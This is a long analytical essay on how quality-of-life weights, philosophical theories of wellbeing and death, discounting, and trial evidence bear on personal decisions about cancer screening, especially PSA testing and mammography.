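Using experienced utility would change some weights a great deal. *Using Happiness to Value Health* (Dolan, 2011) reports a survey of 1,173 Americans who filled in EQ-5D, rated their life satisfaction, and said how strongly they had felt ten emotions the day before. Dolan estimated how much each health problem lowered satisfaction and mood, allowing for income, age, marriage and other circumstances. The table shows his results beside the British time trade-off weights. The three scales differ, so the figures are best compared within a column.

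| Loss from a moderate problem with | Time trade-off | Life satisfaction | Yesterday's mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | −0.021 (a gain) | 0.033 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.134 | 0.182 |

In the time trade-off, moderate anxiety or depression is a little over half as bad as moderate pain, but it is about six times as bad as pain for life satisfaction and four times as bad for mood. In the life satisfaction and mood columns, only the losses from pain and from anxiety or depression are clearly different from zero.

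Part of this result is almost true by definition. The mood score included feeling worried and depressed, so people who ticked "anxious or depressed" on EQ-5D were bound to score badly. The sample was also too small to give reliable results for rare problems. Only three or four people were confined to bed, and they appeared more satisfied with life than people who could walk normally.

Dolan's British data are better. They come from a different health questionnaire and cover about 19,000 people, many of whom answered twice, five years apart. When he compared the same people's answers over time, the estimated effect of poor mental health fell by roughly a third or more. This suggests that some people have a gloomy temperament that lowers both their mental health and happiness scores. Mental health then mattered about as much for happiness as it did in standard gambles, while pain and physical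 limitations mattered less. So the evidence that preference surveys exaggerate physical problems is stronger than the evidence that they underrate anxiety.

The questionnaire may also be at fault. *EQ-5D* has a single question about mood, and *Subjective wellbeing versus utility* found that the questionnaire explains differences in wellbeing poorly. AQoL-8D, which has more psychological and social content, explained them fully, although its weights also come from preferences. *Are subjective well-being measures any better than decision utility measures?*, a reply to Dolan, accepts many of his criticisms of time trade-offs and standard gambles but finds no definitive evidence that happiness surveys do better.

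Another drawback of happiness scores for screening is that no score represents being dead, so we can't say how much anxiety would cancel out an extra month of life. Dolan suggests treating the lowest possible score as equivalent to death, since very few people choose it, but this is only a convenient assumption.

He also limits his proposal to decisions about public money. In private decisions, he says, preferences have "much greater resonance and legitimacy", though knowing what makes people happy could still help.

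### Hausman's objections to both kinds of measure

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that neither preferences nor happiness should determine the weights. Schönhuber (2020) summarises his case in *A Defence of Health-Related Quality of Life Measurement Against Hausman's (2015) Critique*. He argues that when people are asked whether seven healthy years are better than ten years in some unfamiliar condition, their answers are unreliable because hardly anyone has considered the question. People's answers also depend on their beliefs as well as their values. For example, a pianist may give a condition a very low value because she wrongly thinks she could no longer play. Her answer depends on her goals, so Hausman would rather measure how health affects people's goals than ask them to value conditions.

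Measuring happiness would avoid the pianist's mistake, but Hausman objects to it for a different reason. Blind and deaf people often report high wellbeing, and some patients report lower wellbeing after surgery that improved their health. He concludes that it is wrong to value health by its effect on wellbeing at all. A hedonist could consistently accept that blindness is less bad than sighted people suppose. But that would be a strange reason for a sighted person to care less about going blind, when so much of what she now does depends on seeing.

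Hausman (2010), in *Valuing health: a new proposal*, distinguishes the private value of a health state from its public value. The private value depends on the activities a person has chosen, while the public value depends on the whole range of worthwhile activities the state allows. He wants governments to use the public value. As MacKay explains, Hausman's later version sorts health states by six levels of limitation on activity and four levels of suffering, and the public would decide through deliberation or surveys how bad each of the 24 combinations is.

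Schönhuber replies that people's judgements about health states can be biased and still be evidence of wellbeing, and that no measure could take account of everything those judgements depend on. This is a fair defence of using QALYs in a screening programme, which has to use some set of weights. But a woman deciding for herself can correct her own false beliefs by asking patients or doctors what a condition is like, and she needs to consider the private value that Hausman tells governments to ignore. If she is a pianist, the risk that chemotherapy will leave her fingers numb should count for more than it would in any public set of weights.

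### Anxiety and side effects in a screening decision

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of weights could matter. Suppose a false positive causes six weeks of moderate anxiety. The British time trade-off weights subtract 0.071 from the value of full health for the anxiety and another 0.081 for being in less than full health, so the loss is equivalent to 6.4 days in full health.

Suppose we use life satisfaction instead, treating the lowest score as equivalent to death and an ordinary day as worth 0.705, the British average on a scale from 0 to 1. Six weeks of anxiety would then cancel out about 8 ordinary days of life. Six weeks of moderate pain would cancel out 8.6 days by the time trade-off but only 1.3 by life satisfaction. These figures combine American and British data, and the life satisfaction figures depend on Dolan's assumption about death. Still, they suggest that with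 happiness weights a false alarm would count only slightly more and a sore wound much less.

Kahneman's account of attention suggests that anxiety matters most when something keeps reminding people of it. A woman waiting for a biopsy result may think of little else, but she can stop worrying once the doctor clears her. If a scan finds a small abnormality that doctors want to check every six months, each appointment will remind her of it. A calculation that assigns every false positive the same few weeks of worry would leave out this difference.

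Adaptation has the opposite implication for lasting side effects. A person considering bowel screening might worry a lot about ending up with a colostomy. If she cares only about how she will feel, the evidence on patients' moods is a reason to worry less. If she also cares about swimming in public or not planning each day around a bag, losing those things is still a loss even after she gets used to it.

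Critics often say that happiness weights are unfair to patients who adapt, because those patients would get less priority for treatment. Dolan answers that giving priority to patients who adapt is unfair to people who suffer more because they cannot. Neither point applies to a woman choosing only for herself. She still has to decide whether a loss she will hardly notice in five years is serious.

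### The grateful patient

The theories differ most on overdiagnosis. Suppose a 55-year-old woman's mammogram finds a small cancer. She has an operation and radiotherapy, and dies of a stroke at 85. The cancer would never have caused symptoms, but nobody finds this out, and for 30 years she believes that screening saved her life.

A hedonist counts the fear, pain and tiredness of her treatment as losses and her later relief and gratitude as gains. If the losses were equivalent to 0.15 years, the gains would make up for them by improving her next 30 years by an average of 0.005 on the same scale. So according to hedonism, an entirely useless operation could have been good for her.

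There are reasons to doubt that it usually would be. We should compare her life with the one she would have had without the test, in which she would have had no cancer to feel relieved about. Much of her relief only ends a fear that the diagnosis caused, and fear of the cancer returning may outlast it. Her gratitude will probably fade like other feelings, since she will enjoy having survived only when she thinks about it. But these points are about how she feels, so if she really were happier overall, a hedonist would have to say that the mistake did her good.

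She can be worse off on a preference-based account without ever knowing it. Adler (2013) points out in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that people have preferences about things other than their own mental states. This woman wanted to keep her breast intact unless surgery would protect her life, and she did not get that. Her gratitude does not change this, because it rests on a false belief. An objective-list theorist might add that being wrong about such an important event in her life is itself bad for her.

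A hedonist can object that a loss nobody ever notices is not much of a loss. Many people find this convincing about small things, but less so about a spouse's secret affair or an unnecessary mastectomy. Whether the mastectomy was a loss to the woman also depends on which preferences matter. She got the treatment she asked for, so an account based on her actual preferences would count the operation as a success. The operation frustrated only her informed preference, the one she would have had if she had known it was unnecessary.

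Accepting treatment may still have been her best choice given what her doctors knew, since they could not tell that the cancer was harmless. The decision about whether to have the test should take account of the risk of needless treatment, because at that point she can still avoid it by declining.

A standard QALY calculation fits neither theory exactly. It subtracts QALYs for the months of treatment and any lasting symptoms. Once she reports no problems on EQ-5D, her weight returns to 1, and gratitude cannot raise it further. She would have the same weight if the operation had saved her life, so the calculation does not count the fact that it was needless as a separate loss. In the Norwegian simulation by Groeneweg and colleagues, overdiagnosis reduced the QALY total far less than false positives did.

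A woman who minds needless surgery for its own sake would have to add that loss to the QALY total herself. In the Harding Center's figures, screening prevents one death from breast cancer for every five women it overdiagnoses. If preventing a death gains 15 QALYs, each overdiagnosis would have to be as bad as losing three healthy years for overdiagnosis alone to cancel the benefit. Some women might feel that strongly about losing a breast unnecessarily, but three years seems far too much for a small operation that heals well.

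## What theories of wellbeing say about living longer

Screening can lengthen a person's life, but the treatment it leads to may make all the remaining years less healthy. Hedonism and preference-based theories of wellbeing can each favour either the longer life or the healthier one. A hedonist therefore need not put comfort first, and someone with a preference-based account need not put survival first, even though most people badly want to stay alive.

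Suppose a man of 60 will live 20 more years in full health if he declines screening for prostate cancer. If he accepts, treatment will let him live 20.5 more years, but with slight bladder leakage throughout. To keep risk out of the example, assume he knows all this for certain.

Declining gives him 20 QALYs. Accepting gives him 20.5 multiplied by the quality weight for the leakage, so accepting gives more only if the weight is above 20/20.5, or about 0.976. At that weight, the leakage is as bad as losing about nine days in full health every year. The table shows the result for four possible weights.

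| Weight for the leakage | QALYs if he accepts | QALYs if he declines | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, from a survey of the public | 19.89 | 20 | Decline |
| 1, because he would give up no lifetime to avoid it | 20.50 | 20 | Accept |
| 0.99, because it would lower his measured happiness by 1% | 20.30 | 20 | Accept |
| 0.95, from his own time trade-off | 19.48 | 20 | Decline |

The happiness figure is the weight a hedonist would use, and it assumes that we can measure happiness from a point where life is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If the leakage lowered the man's happiness by 5%, a hedonist would tell him to decline. On a preference-based account, accepting is better for a man who would give up no lifetime to avoid leakage, and declining is better for a man who gives life with leakage a weight of 0.95. Neither theory always favours the longer life, but they disagree about what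 would make the extra six months good for him.

### Whether death is bad for the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

- Only pleasant experiences are good in themselves, and only painful ones are bad in themselves.
- Being dead is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
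- Anything else is bad for us only if it causes us to have painful experiences.
- The dead have no experiences, so being dead causes none.

Epicurus concluded that death is nothing to us, though the process of dying can of course hurt.

Someone who accepts these premises can still count the pleasant experiences in the man's extra six months as a benefit of the test. But she would also have to say that missing those months would not be bad for him at all, which is an odd combination.

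Nagel (1970), in *Death*, replied that something can be good or bad for us because of what it prevents, and most philosophers now start from this reply. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, but would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a celebration. On this view, called the deprivation account, death is bad when it deprives a person of more good life. Nagel does not think mere organic survival has any value, so six more months in a permanent coma would not benefit a person.

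Fred Feldman turned the idea into a formula, which the philosopher Kai Draper quotes. The value of an event for a person is the value of the life she would lead if it happened, minus the value of the life she would lead if it did not. Analysts do the same subtraction to find the QALYs gained from a treatment. At the public weight, screening is worth 19.885 − 20 = −0.115 QALYs, a loss of about 42 days in full health. The man's death at 80 may still be bad for him, because he would have enjoyed living longer, but that does not make it worth postponing regardless of what he would have to give up.

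The formula works with any theory of what is good in itself. A hedonist counts the pleasures that death prevents, and someone with a preference-based theory counts the desires it leaves unsatisfied. The man therefore needs a view about what makes life good before he can use the deprivation account to decide whether to accept the test.

Philosophers also disagree about when death harms a person. Ben Bradley thinks it makes her worse off during the time when she would otherwise have been enjoying life. Feldman thinks it is a timeless fact that the life she would have had is better than the one she had. George Pitcher suggested that a death can thwart a desire the person has now, even if she will not die for months. These answers make no difference to an undiscounted total of QALYs. They could matter to someone who discounts future losses, because a loss in the 21st year then counts for less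 than a loss today.

The deprivation account may also count too many things as misfortunes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people would have better lives if they were geniuses, yet it seems wrong to say that their ordinary intelligence harms them. It might be similarly wrong to say that dying at 80 instead of 80 and a half harms someone. But the man only needs to know which of two lives is better for him, and he can still use the formula to work that out without deciding whether missing six months would be a misfortune.

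### Desires that give a reason to go on living

Preference-based accounts give a different explanation of why death is bad. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, takes one from Bernard Williams, who distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire, like the desire to scratch an itch, gives us no reason to stay alive, because we would be just as happy for the itch to go away. A categorical desire does give us a reason, because we want to be there to satisfy it. Wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up is usually categorical. On what McMahan calls the desire-based account, a death is bad only because it prevents the person from satisfying categorical desires about her own life.

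An Epicurean could object that death removes these desires, along with the person who had them, rather than frustrating them. McMahan answers that removing a desire is good enough when the desire is to scratch an itch, but not when it is to finish a book. An author who lost all interest in her book halfway through would not have got what she wanted, and the same is true if she died halfway through.

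Hedonism and the desire-based account can disagree about the value of extra time. Suppose that by 80 the man has done everything he meant to do. He still enjoys his breakfast and his walk while he is alive, but he doesn't want to live longer in order to have them. A hedonist would count six more months of this as six months of pleasure, while on the desire-based account they might add nothing to his wellbeing. Now suppose instead that he is a novelist who needs those months to finish his last book and will be miserable throughout. A hedonist would say he is better off without them, but on the desire-based account they could be among the most valuable of his life.

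Williams also thought that people would eventually run out of categorical desires if they lived long enough. As Hauskeller (2021) describes the argument in *When Death Comes Too Late*, anyone whose life was radically extended would at some point become indifferent to the world and to herself, and would do better to die before then. Most critics have rejected this argument. It also concerns lives far longer than screening can offer, and many people of 80 still have plenty they want to do.

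McMahan's main objection to the desire-based account is that people come to value things they do not want now. Some people become parents only to please a partner, then find that the child matters more to them than anything they cared about before. A teenager who dies loses many goods of middle age that she had no interest in. The 60-year-old man in our example might not care now about the great-grandchild he would meet at 80. If he would love the child once they met, it seems wrong to leave that out when judging what he would gain by living longer.

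One could extend the account to include desires the man would form later. McMahan thinks this adds nothing to the simpler statement that he would lose something he would have valued. A teenager who is hostile to the life she would come to enjoy is also a problem for the extended account, because she has a real desire now not to become the sort of person who enjoys it.

McMahan reports that Peter Singer gave a central place to the desire to go on living, and held that a being that cannot have this desire has no personal interest in continuing to live. McMahan objects that a dog cannot have this desire but does have an interest in further pleasure, which it can get only by staying alive. He also compares two men who want equally strongly to live. One has children to raise and a book to write. The other is very old and ill, has almost nothing to hope for, and wants to live because the thought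 of not existing terrifies him. If the strength of the desire determined how bad death is, death would be equally bad for both men, which McMahan finds clearly wrong.

McMahan thinks death would be somewhat bad for the terrified man just because he wants to live, though not very bad. McMahan's own theory starts with the good things a person would have had if she had lived. It gives a lost good more weight if she already wanted it, or if her earlier efforts would be wasted without it. This seems a better guide to the man's case than enjoyment or desire alone, because six pleasant months would be worth something to him even if he had no plans for them, and more if he did.

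### Which preferences count

Preference-based accounts come in several versions. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, begin with the simplest, on which one outcome is better for a person than another whenever she actually prefers it. They give three standard objections to it. Some preferences, such as a wish to give to charity, are not about the person's own good. Some may be circular, as when someone prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Some rest on mistakes. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he must leave home at six to catch a seven o'clock train prefers to leave at six, but leaving then is not better for him.

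The usual fix is to count only preferences about the person's own life, and to ask what they would prefer if they were consistent and fully informed. Suppose the man's own quality weight is 0.95 and he thinks screening will give him 25 years. He expects 23.75 QALYs, so he wants the test. But with screening he would actually live 20.5 years and get 19.48 QALYs, so his informed preference is against it.

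The restriction to desires about one's own life also matters. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with a serious disease and hoping the stranger is cured. If the stranger recovers years later and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's hope has come true but his own life has not gone any better. Similarly, the man might want the test mainly to reassure his wife, which could be an excellent reason to have it but does not show that the test is good for him.

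To be fully informed, a person must know what life with the side effect is like. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, considered defining a person's good as what he would want if he had "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination" the consequences of every option. Nobody at 60 can do this for the next 20 years. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, adds that there is more than one way to idealise a person's preferences, and that they could give very different results. The idea still has some use, because a man who asks a few patients about leakage will know more than one who does not, even if neither is fully informed.

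Learning more may change his preferences. Suppose his weight is 0.95 now but would be 0.99 after a few years with the condition. Before treatment he prefers to decline, but afterwards he would be glad he accepted. If he declined, he might be glad of that too. Parfit discusses a similar puzzle about someone who can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would regret neither choice. If we consider only the preferences he would have after choosing, whichever option he chooses is better. Parfit's solution is to compare the strength of the preferences he would have in each case.

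Preferences that a choice would create may not count in its favour. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill that would make a happy man abandon his wife, friends and career for a new life that he would find even more satisfying. It argues that the pill could still be bad for him if he does not want to take it. If he refuses, the new desires will never exist, so refusing leaves none of them unsatisfied.

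Getting used to a side effect may or may not involve a change in values. If leakage turns out to bother the man less than he feared, he made a factual mistake and should use the higher weight. If he stops minding only because he has given up swimming and lost interest in it, his values have changed. He can reasonably object at 60 to becoming someone who is content without swimming.

#### Single desires and the whole life

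Parfit also asks whether we should add up a person's desires one by one. He imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but makes the user wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy. On what he calls Summative Theories, this addiction improves her life, because thousands of strong, satisfied desires outweigh her mild regret at being an addict. These theories could give an equally implausible result for prostate treatment. If the treatment left our man with an urgent need to find a toilet six times a day, and he always found one, he would have satisfied about 45,000 extra desires by the time he died.

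Parfit prefers Global Theories, which count only a person's preferences about her whole life or a substantial part of it. The addict would rather not be an addict, and the man would rather not spend his days looking for toilets. McMahan thinks a Summative Theory could still work if it counted frustrated conditional desires as bad but gave no credit for satisfied ones. Finding a toilet in time would then add nothing to the man's life, while failing to find one would make it worse. This change is sensible and brings the sum closer to what he would say about his life as a whole.

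#### Fear of death

If a person's good is determined by informed preferences, then whether a man's wish to live longer counts when it comes only from fear of death depends on what he fears. If he imagines being dead as cold, dark and lonely, he has a false belief, and an informed preference would not rest on it. If he understands that he will feel nothing and still hates the idea, information will not change his mind, so his preference counts in full. McMahan would give it a little weight, which seems more reasonable when the rest of the man's life has so little in it.

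Fear is also a weaker reason for screening than it seems. The man in the example will die at 80 or at 80 and a half, and he may be just as frightened either way. A hedonist would ask whether the test made him less afraid in the meantime. Years of relief could matter more than the extra six months.

Even calm and well-informed preferences can be strange. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If a fully informed man declined ten healthy years because he disliked odd-numbered birthdays, it would be hard to believe that declining was best for him. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This definition handles such cases, but it requires a judgement about which things are worth wanting.

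### What his own weights leave out

QALYs can account for many personal reasons if the man uses his own weight instead of the public's. An interviewer could ask him how many years in full health would be as good as 20.5 years with leakage. If he says about 19.5, that implies he prefers to decline screening. His answer reflects his love of swimming, his embarrassment about pads and anything else he dislikes about the condition. In this example, a weight based on his answer about this exact future cannot conflict with his choice.

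However, some reasons, such as an absolute priority for survival, do not fit into a weight for a state of health. Suppose the man would never give up any time to avoid any side effect, but would still rather not have leakage. A weight of 0.999 is too low, because it implies that he would give up about a week out of 20.5 years to avoid leakage. A weight of 1 leads to the right choice about screening, but it wrongly implies that he is indifferent between 20 years with leakage and 20 years without it. His preferences instead fit the rule of choosing the longest life and using quality only to break ties. If he applied this rule strictly, he would accept years of severe pain for one more hour of life. Few people would stand by that on reflection, though they might follow the rule within limits.

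He might also want to live long enough for a particular event, such as his granddaughter's graduation in 20 years and three months. At the public weight, screening loses him the equivalent of 42 healthy days, so he should accept it if attending is worth more to him than that. At his own weight of 0.95, the loss is about 190 days, and attending might not be worth that much. He can add the event to the calculation separately, but he cannot include it in the weight for leakage, because another man with the same leakage might have no granddaughter. If the graduation were in 19 years, he would see it without screening, and he would need another reason to value the extra six months.

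Projects can matter in the same way, and they can also change the value of years already lived. Michael Lockwood, whom McMahan quotes, compares plans that an early death cuts short to "roads that lead nowhere". If our man spends 20 years on a history of his town and dies three months before finishing it, much of that work may have been for nothing. QALY totals would not include this loss, because his health in those years is the same whether or not he finishes. But he could decide at 60 to write a shorter book. Projects give him a strong reason to accept screening only if he cannot adjust them. They can also be a reason to decline, for example if leakage would prevent long visits to archives.

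His plans help to explain why he cares about having more time later rather than earlier. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that since we do not mind not having existed before we were born, we should not mind not existing after we die. Someone could argue similarly that the man would not care about having started life six months earlier, so he should not care about ending it six months later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people have aims they are still pursuing. Extra time at the end of his life, unlike extra time at the beginning, would let the man continue what he is doing now. A person who cared only about her lifetime total of pleasure would have no reason to prefer the later time to the earlier.

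Finally, he may care about the shape of his life. Living with leakage for 20.5 years would reduce his total by 0.615 QALYs at the public weight. So would 19.5 years in full health followed by one very bad year with a weight of 0.385. The two futures have the same length and QALY total, but he might much prefer the first because he does not want his family to remember him as he would be in that last year. Another man might choose the second to have 19.5 years without leakage. Healthy-years equivalents can represent both men's preferences because they value a whole future at once.

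Parfit gives an extreme example of the same problem, a choice between 50 years of great happiness, love and achievement and an unlimited number of years barely worth living. If the good in each day simply adds up, the second life is better once it is long enough. In QALYs, 50 years at a weight of 1 make 50, and 501 years at a weight of 0.1 make 50.1. Parfit would prefer the 50 years and thinks they would be the better life. McMahan agrees, though he thinks Parfit's other arguments against adding up desires fail. Anyone who shares their view has to reject QALY maximisation as a complete account of what is good for a person. But the example involves centuries of very low-quality life, so it is little help in deciding whether six more months of life are worth slight leakage.

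### Whether discounting is a mistake

The side effect begins at 60 and the benefit comes at 80, so the choice can depend on how much the man values his distant future. If he discounts later years at 3.5% a year, the weight at which screening becomes worthwhile rises from 0.976 to about 0.983. With a weight of 0.98, he would get 20.09 QALYs from screening without discounting and should accept it, but at a 3.5% discount rate he would prefer to decline. With a weight of 0.99, he would prefer to decline only if he discounted at more than about 8% a year.

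If Broome is right that good counts equally at every time of life, the man's preference for having good things sooner doesn't show what is better for him. But Broome thinks a person's preferences may be good evidence of how bad a state is at a given time, so we could take the weight for leakage from the man's answers. The economist Arthur Pigou thought preferring good things sooner was irrational, but Parfit argued that it might not be.

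One defence of discounting is based on how people change. McMahan says that two stages of a life are psychologically connected when the person in the later stage remembers the earlier one, carries out intentions formed in it, or keeps the same desires, beliefs and character. He argues that a person's present interest in a future good, which he later called a time-relative interest, is weaker if she will have fewer of these connections to her present self when she enjoys it. This explains why many people think death is worse for a 30-year-old than for a newborn, who loses more years but has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it would become.

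To support the idea, McMahan imagines a creature with no memory beyond a few seconds and no thought of the future, whose experiences are nearly all very pleasant. It seems to have little personal interest in staying alive, but a hedonist who simply adds up pleasure has to say that its death would be a great loss to it. The example is persuasive about such a creature, but a man of 60 will normally share many memories and aims with himself at 80.

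People seem to discount in roughly the way this theory describes. In experiments reported in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, the more connected participants felt to a later part of their lives, the less they discounted benefits they would receive then, including money and good days at work. This is evidence about why people discount, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

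McMahan and Broome may be answering different questions. Broome asks which life is better as a whole, and McMahan asks how much a person has at stake now. The answer to McMahan's question changes with time, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it alone. At 60 our man has a weak interest in the six months after his 80th birthday. At 80 he will have a strong one, but it will be too late to have the test. Tomasik's reply to people who make reckless choices, that if preferences matter then the preferences of a person's future selves matter too, also applies here. The man can expect to want more life at 80 whether or not he accepts screening, and he would be ignoring that desire if he decided only by his interests at 60.

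Discounting is a poor reason to decline for a man who stays much the same. The choice is harder if he expects to have severe dementia by 80, with few of his memories and none of his present aims. Broome would count any good in those last six months in full, and so would a hedonist if they were pleasant, but McMahan would count them for much less. The man at 60 might reasonably agree with McMahan and prefer 20 years without leakage to six more months of a life he can barely think of as his own.

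## What trials and patient questionnaires have measured

The 60-year-old man in the last example knew for certain that with screening he would live six months longer and have slight leakage. Real patients have only averages from research. Trials measure how many deaths screening prevents, and questionnaires measure how patients feel and what they can do. Prostate screening is a useful case because researchers have studied both outcomes for decades. It starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. A high level can mean cancer, but harmless enlargement of the prostate and urine infections also raise it.

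### Prostate cancer deaths in two large trials

The longest follow-up comes from a European trial that began in 1993. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report on 162,236 men in eight countries who were 55 to 69 when they joined. The researchers randomly assigned each man to repeated offers of a PSA test or to a control group that received no invitation. The screening group received two to eight offers, usually four years apart, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*.

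NEJM Clinician reports that after a median of 23 years, prostate cancer had killed 1.4% of the screening group and 1.6% of the control group. The unrounded difference was 0.22 percentage points, so screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited (95% confidence interval 306 to 943). At 16 years, the figure was one for every 628. Anssi Auvinen, one of the trial's leaders, says in Tampere University's *Study confirms sustained reduction in prostate cancer mortality with PSA screening* (2025) that the effect starts to fade when screening stops and largely disappears within nine years.

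Screening also found 27 more cases of cancer per 1,000 men, according to *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, a doctor's commentary on the trial in Sensible Medicine. That is about 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

The British trial, CAP, tested a single invitation to PSA screening. In *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality*, Martin, Turner and colleagues report on 415,357 men aged 50 to 69 at 573 medical practices in England and Wales. The researchers randomly chose which practices would invite their patients. After 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 0.69% of the invited men and 0.78% of the others, a difference of one death for about every 1,100 men invited.

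These figures show the effect of being invited, but a man deciding whether to have the test wants to know the effect of the test itself. According to *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer*, 40% of the men in CAP's invited group had the test, compared with 10–15% of the control group. The invitation therefore raised the share of men tested by 25 to 30 percentage points. If it affected deaths only by getting more men tested, the test cut the risk of dying from prostate cancer by about 0.3 percentage points among the men who had it because they were invited, or roughly one fewer death per 300 men. This is a very rough estimate, because CAP's result was only just statistically significant.

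Comparing men who attend screening with men who don't would give a less reliable answer. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* (Bennett, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives 15-year figures of this kind from the European trial. Men who attended three rounds had 6.6 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 than uninvited men, but men who ignored every invitation had 4.6 more. Ignoring an invitation doesn't cause cancer, so the men who stayed away must have differed in other ways. The men who attended three rounds were also a selected group, because they had to stay alive and free of diagnosed cancer for years to do so.

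Bennett and colleagues pooled the European and British trials with an American one and found 0.96 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men invited, over 9.5 to 22 years. They rated the certainty of the evidence on prostate cancer deaths as low or very low, the bottom two of the four levels in the standard GRADE system, largely because of weaknesses in how the trials were carried out. In the American trial, more men had PSA tests in the control group than in the screening group. This kind of weakness makes screening look less effective than it is, so a low rating doesn't mean the true benefit is probably smaller. The reviewers finished their search in July 2024, before the 23-year European results came out.

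### Why total deaths hardly change

The European trial was too small to detect the expected effect of screening on total deaths, a fall of 0.22 percentage points. In each group, 49% of the men died of something other than prostate cancer. When about half the men in groups of this size die, chance alone can easily make their death rates differ by half a percentage point, more than twice the expected fall. A trial would need about 1.6 million men to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. The curves for total deaths look identical in the two groups, but Sensible Medicine goes too far in concluding that detecting prostate cancer does not prolong life.

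Counting deaths also misses extra years of life. Suppose a man joins the trial at 60, and screening prevents his death from prostate cancer at 78, but he dies of a heart attack at 82. He counts as one death after 23 years of follow-up with or without screening, although screening gave him four more years.

Screening may kill some people while saving others. In CAP, eight prostate cancer deaths in the invited group and seven in the control group were related to a biopsy or treatment, so deaths of this kind seem to be rare. But a fatal heart attack some time after surgery might not appear in that count. In total, 23.2% of the invited group and 23.3% of the control group died from any cause. The fall in prostate cancer deaths alone would produce this difference, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out no change or a small increase in total deaths.

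In *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden harm from screening by counting deaths from causes other than the target cancer in 17 screening trials with 1.3 million participants. The rate was 0.2% higher with screening, with an interval from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. Screening therefore cannot be causing many such deaths on average across these tests.

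For prostate screening, though, even a small increase in deaths from other causes could matter. Prostate cancer caused about 4% of deaths in the control groups, so preventing a fifth of prostate cancer deaths would reduce total deaths by only 0.8%. A 0.9% rise in other deaths would cancel that. In trials of scans for smokers, lung cancer caused about 26% of deaths. Preventing a fifth of those would reduce total deaths by 5.1%, which a 0.9% rise in other deaths could not cancel.

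### Estimates of lifetime gained

In 2023 Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests*, pooled 18 trials with 2.1 million participants. They concluded that the evidence does not support the claim that common cancer screening tests extend lives, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy, a camera examination of the lower bowel. In the table, a relative risk below 1 means fewer deaths from any cause with screening.

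| Test | Follow-up (years) | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Reported gain in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 13 | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.04) | 0 (−190 to 237) |
| Test for blood in stool, every two years | 15 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) | 0 (−55 to 55) |
| Sigmoidoscopy | 15 | 0.98 (0.95 to 1.00) | 110 (0 to 274) |
| Colonoscopy | 10 | 0.99 (0.96 to 1.04) | 37 (−146 to 146) |
| PSA test | 10 | 0.99 (0.98 to 1.01) | 37 (−37 to 73) |
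| Lung scan for current or former smokers | 10 | 0.97 (0.88 to 1.08) | 107 (−286 to 430) |

The relative risks are more trustworthy than the estimates of days gained. The researchers calculated the days by multiplying the length of follow-up by the relative fall in deaths, so a 1% fall over ten years became 1% of ten years, or 37 days. But only about 13% of the men in the PSA trials died in that time, so a 1% fall means 1.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 men. If each of those men lived for five more years within the trial, the average gain would be about 2.4 days. Any years they lived after the trial ended would add to that.

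Critics have mostly raised other objections. Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *About cancer screenings and saving lives* that 10 to 15 years of follow-up is too short, that many invited people did not attend, and that the trials were too small to measure the effect on total deaths. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2023) objected to the choice of mammography data, which left out younger women. Including them would have changed the relative risk from 1.00 to 0.99. When Bretthauer and colleagues included them, they estimated a gain of 47 days, with an interval from −142 to 237 days.

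Newer trials of bowel screening have not settled the question. HealthDay's *Sigmoidoscopy Screening Can Reduce Colorectal Cancer Incidence, Death* (2026) reports that, after 23 years, a trial of a single sigmoidoscopy found fewer bowel cancers in both sexes and fewer deaths from bowel cancer in men. *What is confirmed in colorectal cancer screening?* reports that 11.03% of the screening group and 11.04% of the control group died within ten years in the main colonoscopy trial.

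Stracci and colleagues also object to averaging the gain over everyone screened, since nobody expects a seat belt to lengthen the life of a driver who never crashes. If screening gives one man in 456 another ten years, the average gain is eight days. Like Amanda, a cautious man needs to know more than that average. It also combines gains with any losses, so a net reduction of two deaths per 1,000 could mean that screening saved two men, or that it saved three and killed one.

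### Quality of life in the Finnish trial

Finland ran the largest part of the European trial. Booth, Rissanen and colleagues (2012), in *Health-related quality of life in the Finnish trial of screening*, surveyed men with prostate cancer and a random sample of 2,200 men from the whole trial. The random sample allowed a fair comparison of invited and uninvited men. They found a small long-term advantage for screening among men with cancer, but concluded that there was "little impact overall in the trial population".

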